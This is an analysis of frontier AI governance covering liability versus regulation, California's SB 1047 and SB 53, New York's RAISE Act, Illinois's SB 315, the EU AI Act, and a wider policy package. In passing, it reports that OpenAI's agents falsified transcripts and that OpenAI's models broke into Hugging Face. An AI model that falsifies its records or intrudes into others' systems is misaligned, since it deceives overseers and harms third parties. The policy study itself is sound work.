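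| | A: sealed test site | B: alert engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Cut in the probability of disaster | 5 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Expected harm avoided | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer's expected saving | $1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Does liability work? | No | Yes |
| Does a mandate work? | Yes | No |

The sealed site is worth building because it costs $3 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so the site saves it only 5% of that, or $1 billion. The developer will therefore build the site only if a regulator requires it to. Alert engineers save the developer more than they cost, so the threat of liability is enough to make it keep them alert. A mandate for alertness would fail because the developer could claim to comply without doing so.

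Liability alone produces a net benefit to society of $1.7 billion and a mandate alone $2 billion. Together they produce $3.7 billion.

These results depend on the figures. If the developer had more than $60 billion to lose, it would build the sealed site without a mandate. If victims had less than a 75% chance of winning full compensation, the developer would no longer pay for alert engineers. So liability depends on victims being able to prove their case, even for alert engineers, the safeguard it suits best.

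### Several layers of protection

A government may also want several laws because any one of them can miss a danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of three laws misses 20% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that one shared flaw defeats all three laws:

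0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008) = 0.1072, or about 10.7%

The shared flaw makes the laws as a group about 13 times more likely to fail. Adding a fourth law with the same flaw would only reduce the failure rate to about 10.1%, while halving the chance of the flaw would reduce the failure rate to about 5.8%.

The three state laws on frontier AI have matching definitions of a reportable incident, so all three could miss a break-in that hurts nobody. Passing the same law in a fourth state would do little to fix that.

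Extra laws help most when they rely on different information and different enforcers. An inspector can examine a laboratory before an accident, while a court can question witnesses and force the company to hand over documents afterwards. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that an industry would find it harder to capture many courts in different states than one agency. They add that AI companies may still be rich enough to influence several courts, and that industries have long lobbied legislatures to limit lawsuits.

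Courts and regulators are never fully independent of each other. If a developer breaks a safety rule, courts will usually treat that as strong evidence of negligence. This makes the rule more effective, but a badly written rule could mislead the court too. Courts and regulators may also rely on the same developer records, so transcripts like those that OpenAI's agents falsified could mislead both an inspector and a jury.

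### Can liability deter an AI catastrophe?

Weil thinks that courts could deal with judgment-proof developers by making them pay for near misses. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

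0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The court would add this $2 billion to the victims' compensation as punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. Each victim would receive an extra $20 million. The developer would pay, while it still had the money, for the catastrophe it had risked.

Weil acknowledges that current law makes such a large punitive award difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award many times the victim's actual loss. Here the award would be 200 times that loss. A legislature could change those rules, but a jury would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence. That is true of a regulator deciding how strict to be overall, but an inspector enforcing a simple containment rule doesn't have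 to estimate that probability.

The size of the award is also a problem. A $2 billion award fully reflects the risk only if every use of such a system leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion, the hypothetical developer's total assets. Weil accepts that the plan fails if near misses are unlikely. It could also fail if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent catastrophes.

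Weil would therefore add strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. Weil was still proposing this combination in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer couldn't release its model unless an insurer or its investors agreed to cover the risk. This resembles a licence from an insurer, and Weil agrees that it is partly regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI risks seen so far, but a $100 billion catastrophe would be a very different risk.

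Another proposal, in Lawfare, would make frontier companies share the cost of a catastrophe when the company responsible can't pay. Five developers with $20 billion each would together have just enough to cover the disaster in the invented example. The company that caused it would still lose only its own $20 billion, so its incentive to take care would not change. But its rivals would have a reason to watch it closely, as reactor owners do under Price-Anderson.

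Weil's critics want to keep liability but not to rely on it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main form of liability for AI developers. Negligence can cover stolen models and models used only inside a company, which the law on defective products often can't. It also takes account of a model's public benefits, which strict liability might discourage. Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned.

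Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan thinks liability can't deter harms large enough to bankrupt a developer. It may also discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, because the results could help someone sue them. This is especially worrying for frontier AI, where the public depends on developers to discover many of the dangers. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government urgently needs powers to make sure, directly or through neutral experts, that developers investigate and reduce the risks. A duty to test models and report the results would correct for the way liability can discourage both.

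Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A victim who does find out may have to work out whether the developer, the user or a company that modified the model was responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI undermines the law's usual assumptions that investigators can trace a harm to its cause and show who was at fault.

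Money is a poor remedy for some harms, even when the cause is clear. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that combining liability with safety regulation may be best when compensation is only partial, as it is after a death. Its model concerns victims who can reduce their own exposure to a danger, which most people could not do in an AI catastrophe. If a disaster killed a large part of the population, or the courts stopped working, nobody could collect damages.

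Liability is therefore most useful against harms that are traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for. Weil and the critics disagree about how much to rely on it, but both want other tools as well. Weil calls liability the centrepiece and would use regulation to fill the gaps, while van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two.

### Several tools or several statutes?

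Congress might still need to pass only one act. A single statute could require safety tests, let victims sue, make developers buy insurance and give each job to a different enforcer. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, suggests that federal legislation could make it easier to coordinate liability with insurance, testing and disclosure. The Atomic Energy Act already combines licensing and liability.

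Separating laws by subject may still make sense. Toner and Fist doubted that one regulatory structure could cover the newest general-purpose models, older models that are still dangerous, and advanced versions of narrow systems such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold. A compute threshold might suit the newest models but miss the others.

Separate bills can also move at their own speed, while a dispute over one part of a combined bill could delay the rest. In the House of Representatives, the Judiciary Committee handles most liability law, the Science Committee oversees the government's AI testing center, and the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls. A bill covering all three subjects could go to all three committees.

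Experience in the states offers some support for dividing AI regulation among several laws. SB 1047, which included liability, failed. Its successors in California and New York became law after liability was removed, though their sponsors also dropped other disputed duties. But when a bill is split, the harder part may never pass. A combined bill lets legislators trade one provision for another, such as limits on state laws in return for stronger federal inspections.

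Separate acts can also limit the damage if a court finds one of them unconstitutional. Courts usually remove only the invalid part of a statute if the rest can work without it, and Congress can add a clause asking them to do so. But they sometimes strike down the whole statute, as the Supreme Court did in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) after finding part of a federal law on sports betting unconstitutional. Separate AI acts would be safer from such a ruling only if they didn't all depend on the invalid provision.

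## What do the frontier AI laws already passed cover, and what do they miss?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly disclosure laws. They require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, but no official decides whether the rules are good enough. The EU's AI Act goes further, as did an earlier California bill.

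### The bill that failed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, with support from Geoffrey Hinton and other AI pioneers, as GZERO Media (2024) reported. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to carry out a full shutdown of the model. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

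The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. CSIS points out that European legislators never considered duties for computing providers or a compulsory shutdown switch, so California's bill was stricter than the AI Act in these respects.

The penalties were much larger than those in SB 53. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would have been $10 million, ten times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53.

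Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a model's most basic uses. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, other critics objected that nobody could update the compute threshold.

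Newsom then commissioned a group of academics to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any bill. It described its principles, which included transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, as a package. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. His first objection still applies to the new law, which uses the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. But SB 53 requires less of the companies it covers than the vetoed bill did. It has no shutdown switch, no ban on unreasonably risky models and no duties for computing providers. His second objection and the industry's opposition therefore explain the different outcome better than his first objection does.

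### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, listing such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

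A large developer must also have a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use. Its report on each new model must summarise the risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

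The California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, but it can give a poor answer without breaking the law.

The most useful part of SB 53 allows fines against a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Before, a company that broke a published safety promise risked mainly its reputation. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but they face no penalty under the act if they don't, because its fines apply only to large developers.

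Whistleblower protection has a similar limit. The act bars developers from punishing employees who tell officials about a catastrophic danger or a violation, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The definition of a critical incident also leaves out some serious events. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it had led to death, injury or a catastrophe, and by then the state would have lost its best chance to warn anyone.

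### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a much stricter version of the RAISE Act. That version banned developers from releasing any model they found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* puts the original maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

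Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, copied most of California's definitions and duties. They also removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

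The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is still stricter than California's law in some ways. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer has good reason to believe that one has happened, so the developer can't wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. Developers also need the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services to depart from the three-month schedule for internal risk summaries. The office can add reporting requirements without new legislation. However, New York dropped its whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

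Illinois's SB 315 combines New York's deadline with California's whistleblower protection and adds a duty that both states had rejected, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state with such a requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law nevertheless closely follows New York's and California's.

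The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, contains several protections against auditors who favor the developer. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. But the developer still chooses the auditor. The audit also tests only whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

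### The European Union

The AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models than the American laws do, and the AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about 15 more fell between the two thresholds. Developers often keep secret how much computation their models used, so the real counts are probably higher, and outsiders can't always tell which companies the American laws cover. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General propose covering smaller developers, but legislators removed that provision.

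European law also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, not just disclose them. Those risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American laws don't cover. A company that described its precautions honestly but took too few could break European law while complying with SB 53.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They also agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other harm within 15. These deadlines are less effective because the definition of a serious incident is uncertain. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show the AI Office that it complies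 in some other way.

### The four laws compared

The Illinois entries on reporting and penalties come from the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, not the 15 days CSIS gives.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the heaviest duties** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the AI Office designates |
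| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models and internal risks; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models and internal risks; register and pay a levy | California's duties, plus registration, a fee and a yearly independent audit | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models and keep records |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
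| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General; new office handles registration | Attorney General; emergency management agency handles registration | European Commission, through the AI Office |
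| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026 |

The gap between European and state fines grows with a company's revenue. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $300 million. Its largest state fine for a single violation would be $3 million in New York or Illinois and $1 million in California.

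### Why the milder bills passed

CSIS compared six bills, including SB 1047, with European rules and voluntary industry commitments, and found that strict state bills failed while milder ones passed. Some bills passed only after losing their toughest provisions. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because legislators elsewhere moved towards its milder terms after it passed.

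This describes the record up to June 2026 well, but it may not predict what happens next. Only three laws have passed, and the analysis ended before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Illinois's audit requirement also shows that a stricter duty can survive.

Laws that succeed politically can still be inadequate. CSIS cites ratings by the research group SaferAI, in which the best company scored only 34% for the maturity of its risk management. A law that copies current practice therefore has the same weaknesses. Such a law can still be worth having, because it makes abandoning precautions harder for companies when competition increases.

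John Bailey takes a more favourable view in AEI's October 2026 comparison of the three state laws. He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no public standard at all, since a regulator could revise its standards more quickly than a legislature could.

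### When disclosure is the only law

California's legislators didn't expect transparency to be enough. They wrote in the findings of SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the act contains no general duty to take such care.

Companies set the standard instead, which can give them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises to use 100 million tokens in every hacking test and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both use 10 million, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

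An early dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a company's own safety commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's commitments required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. A regulator that wrote the standard could have settled what it meant, but under SB 53 only a lawsuit by the Attorney General could do so.

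California also doesn't require routine checks of what companies disclose. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but the act gives it no right to inspect a laboratory. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but must first learn that it is false, perhaps from an employee or from another company that was attacked. Illinois's auditors will help check disclosures from 2028, but they won't judge whether a framework is good enough.

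None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release because a model is too dangerous. A developer might promise in its framework to hold back such a model, but under California's act the penalty for breaking that promise would be at most $1 million. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, as the company chose to do, and that another company might have decided differently.

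The acts don't compensate victims, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations. In a suit under the general law, a company's published framework might help a victim prove negligence if the company ignored a precaution it had described as necessary. But that gives the company's lawyers another reason to keep the framework vague.

The laws are weakest before release. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. The state receives only confidential summaries of internal risks, which may arrive three months after a dangerous test. Those summaries cover the assessments the company has made, so they would omit any danger that nobody there thought to assess.

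### The critics and the reply

On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They argued that the summer's incidents showed companies could not be trusted to set their own safety rules. They asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to require independent evaluation of models, both before release and before internal use. They also wanted states to remain free to go further.

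The letter's immediate target was voluntary transparency, and its signatories wanted to protect strong state laws. But their main demand applies to those laws too, because SB 53 also leaves the standards to companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, was one of the five people who signed as individuals. The letter doesn't propose particular standards or ask for a new agency, so Congress could meet its demands by giving an existing agency more power.

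Defenders of the state laws reply that good standards need evidence nobody has yet. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can be better. Brookings also presents the law as a way to gather evidence to inform future regulation.

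Two of these defenders, Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also worked on the California report that inspired SB 53. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and a third author of the Carnegie report now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Singer and colleagues still want to go further than SB 53, with stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research.

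The argument from evidence depends on what information the laws collect. SB 53 arguably didn't require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, the most informative incident so far. Reports are confidential, and the public will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying a company.

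Governments could learn more by sharing reports. New York's office may pass them to other public bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. States might then see that what looked like a single accident in each of them was part of a pattern. But sharing can't recover information that no law required a company to report.

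### Results so far

The laws have most clearly affected what companies write in their documents. OpenAI, for example, left its stricter promises out of the framework it wrote to comply with the laws, as one would expect if companies fear fines for promising too much. It's hard to credit the laws with much more, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. SB 53 is more likely to change the behaviour of companies that had disclosed less, or to matter when a company is tempted to break a promise.

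OpenAI is known to have reported the Hugging Face break-in under European law. But outsiders can't tell how many incident reports have been filed in California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first summary of them isn't due until 2027.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced further AI bills on the first day of their new session, in December. The bills would create independent oversight of frontier developers and address AI systems that improve themselves.

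## Which laws would a full package contain?

Existing frontier AI laws apply mainly to developers and mainly require them to disclose information. A full package would also cover companies that make chips, rent out computing power or sell synthetic DNA, and the people who use the finished models. It would protect employees who report dangers, make it easier for victims to sue, and specify what rival developers may lawfully discuss with each other.

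### From chips to end users

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the media call all of them "AI legislation", whether they concern fake videos or rogue AI systems. Their paper, published by the Institute for Law & AI, sorts laws by the harm they address and whom they target, and divides the industry into seven stages. The table gives a law or bill for each stage.

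| Stage | What a law can do there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip designers and manufacturers** | Control who can buy advanced chips | GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports |
| **Cloud computing providers** | Control who can rent computing power | Commerce Department rule of 19 November 2026 |
| **Data suppliers** | Limit the collection of personal data | Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act |
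| **Model developers** | Require tests, security and registration | FRONTIER Act |
| **Application deployers** | Restrict particular uses | Illinois's law on AI in hiring |
| **Enabling platforms** | Make intermediaries block or remove harmful material | TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images |
| **End users** | Punish misuse | AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill on impersonation |

Companies that make DNA to order fit best among the enabling platforms, because someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model still needs a supplier.

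A restriction near the top of the table affects everyone further down, which makes it powerful but blunt. A shortage of chips, for example, slows medical research as well as weapons research. A criminal law at the bottom affects only people who misuse a model, but the police have to catch them one at a time. Curl and Rozenshtein advise legislators to identify the harm precisely and then target whoever is best placed to prevent it, but they don't recommend particular laws.

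### Chips, cloud computing and model security

A safety law can do little about a laboratory in a country that ignores it, but chip controls can at least slow that laboratory down. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the sensitive items that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

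American chip controls left a large loophole: Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the Commerce Department has since 19 November required a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That would slow Moonshot without stopping it, and the rule does not make American developers more careful.

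On 3 December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Legislators often attach other measures to this bill because Congress passes one every year, but this doesn't always work. The Senate's 2025 version included the GAIN AI Act, but the final text didn't. According to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*, the act would require chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to entities tied to countries of concern. The act is more about who gets scarce chips than about safety.

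Cloud companies could also tell the government who is renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, and California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar duty. Without such a duty, a company could train a covered model on rented machines before any regulator knew about it. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing.

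All these controls lose much of their value if someone steals a finished model, because the thief doesn't have to train anything. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. According to Belfield, no developer in 2024 had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable governments.

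The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish how they protect their model weights. Any frontier developer would also have to report unauthorised access to its weights even if nobody had been hurt. California's law doesn't require a report in that case. The bill doesn't specify a level of security, though the Commerce Department could set one in its rules on safety frameworks.

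### Safety duties and a register of models

Safety duties and tests are the centre of the package because several other parts depend on them. The leading federal examples are the FRONTIER Act's frameworks and inspections and the compulsory government tests in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938. Without such duties, a chip rule might reveal that a company was training a huge model, but nobody would have to find out whether the model was dangerous.

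In July 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a more modest tool, a national register of the most advanced models. Hadfield argues that governments can't regulate models they don't know about, and notes that they already register cars, pesticides, medical devices and companies. A developer would disclose in confidence a model's size, its training data, the tests it had run and the risks it knew of, but would not have to meet any standard. The threshold would initially be just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. The three chose this level because it marked the limit of what governments knew, not because they thought models became dangerous there.

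Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work in the country. This duty would give foreign developers a reason to register and let the government quickly stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. A register with that power is close to a licensing system, although it would accept every model at first. The FRONTIER Act's register would be much weaker, because it would list companies instead of models and place no duty on buyers.

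Hadfield also wants governments to register AI agents. If an agent signs a contract or commits fraud, anyone harmed has to know whom to sue. Companies already solve this by naming someone who can receive legal papers on their behalf. An agent's registration could name a responsible person or company, and a government could revoke the registration if the agent broke the law. Without a register, better liability laws might not help a victim who can't identify the defendant.

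Hadfield has also proposed, with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, a market in regulation. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Competing private firms would work out the technical requirements, and the government would license the firms whose methods achieved the outcome. The FRONTIER Act's private inspectors resemble these firms, and under either scheme developers would choose their own inspector or regulator.

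### Whistleblower protection

A developer's engineers are in its laboratory every day, while an inspector sees it only occasionally. But the engineers may stay silent if they could lose their jobs for speaking up. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to severance and non-disclosure agreements AI companies have allegedly used to discourage people from going to the government. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees could have lost their vested shares for criticising the company.

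Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced a bill on this in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or their own managers. It covers three kinds of report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
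- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay, and compensation for other losses. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration.

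The second kind of report is the most valuable, because many dangerous decisions at a frontier developer break no law. The bill would also protect far more people than California's act, which covers only staff who work on catastrophic risk. Without this protection, a regulator would learn about most internal problems only from the company that caused them.

### Liability and insurance

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it without excessive difficulty.

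The directive fills a gap for consumers, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. A manufacturer is also not liable if it shows that it never put the product on the market, so the directive would not cover the unreleased model most responsible for the break-in.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered businesses too. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, on the same day as the product directive, for cases where someone was at fault. If a company had broken a duty of care, courts would often have presumed that this caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI must therefore rely on 27 different national laws. Because the two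 directives were proposed separately, legislators could keep the product directive and drop the harder one.

American bills would change developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published technical information about their models. That protection could leave victims worse off than under existing law.

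None of the frontier AI laws in force requires insurance, and companies may struggle to buy it voluntarily. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies. If liability rules become stricter but insurance remains optional, victims of a large accident may win their cases and still not be paid.

### Synthetic DNA and cyber defence

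Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish laws that weaken attackers from laws that strengthen defenders. Most frontier AI rules are meant to weaken attackers by limiting what they can get from a model. Defenses such as screening DNA orders and repairing software protect people even when an attacker uses a stolen or foreign model.

A DNA supplier can screen orders by comparing each one with known toxins and viruses and checking who the customer is. Many suppliers do this voluntarily, but a customer can look for one that doesn't. A 2024 federal framework required government-funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A 2023 bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, would have required suppliers to screen.

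AI also makes screening harder. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers then improved it, but it still missed about 3% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. A screening law would therefore need a way to keep the required software up to date. Even imperfect screening is useful, because it doesn't depend on which model the customer used or how well the developer tested that model.

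A full package would also support cyber defence. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, the delay helped only those that used the time to fix their software. Much of the world's software relies on free components that volunteers maintain, often with little money. Without support, they may be unable to use the time that restricting a dangerous model gives defenders. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, would have supported people who maintain critical components. It would also have commissioned a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software.

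### Rules for particular uses

Fake intimate images and biased hiring tools fall outside frontier laws, so they need rules of their own. Legislators have found it much easier to agree on these rules. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all states ban intimate deepfakes, and that more than half restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images once someone notifies them.

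Laws on how AI is used have their own difficulties. Federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they could have discouraged parody and satire. Rules against bias need a definition of fairness, and researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which can't be satisfied together.

Fraud is simpler because it is already illegal. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would prohibit using AI to impersonate a real or invented person to defraud someone. It would also set up a government working group on such fraud. Such a law would barely affect frontier developers, so Congress could pass it without deciding whether they need a regulator.

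### Letting rivals discuss safety

American antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If the leading developers agreed to delay their most dangerous models, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to limit supply. Chatbot subscribers made a similar argument on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

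In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

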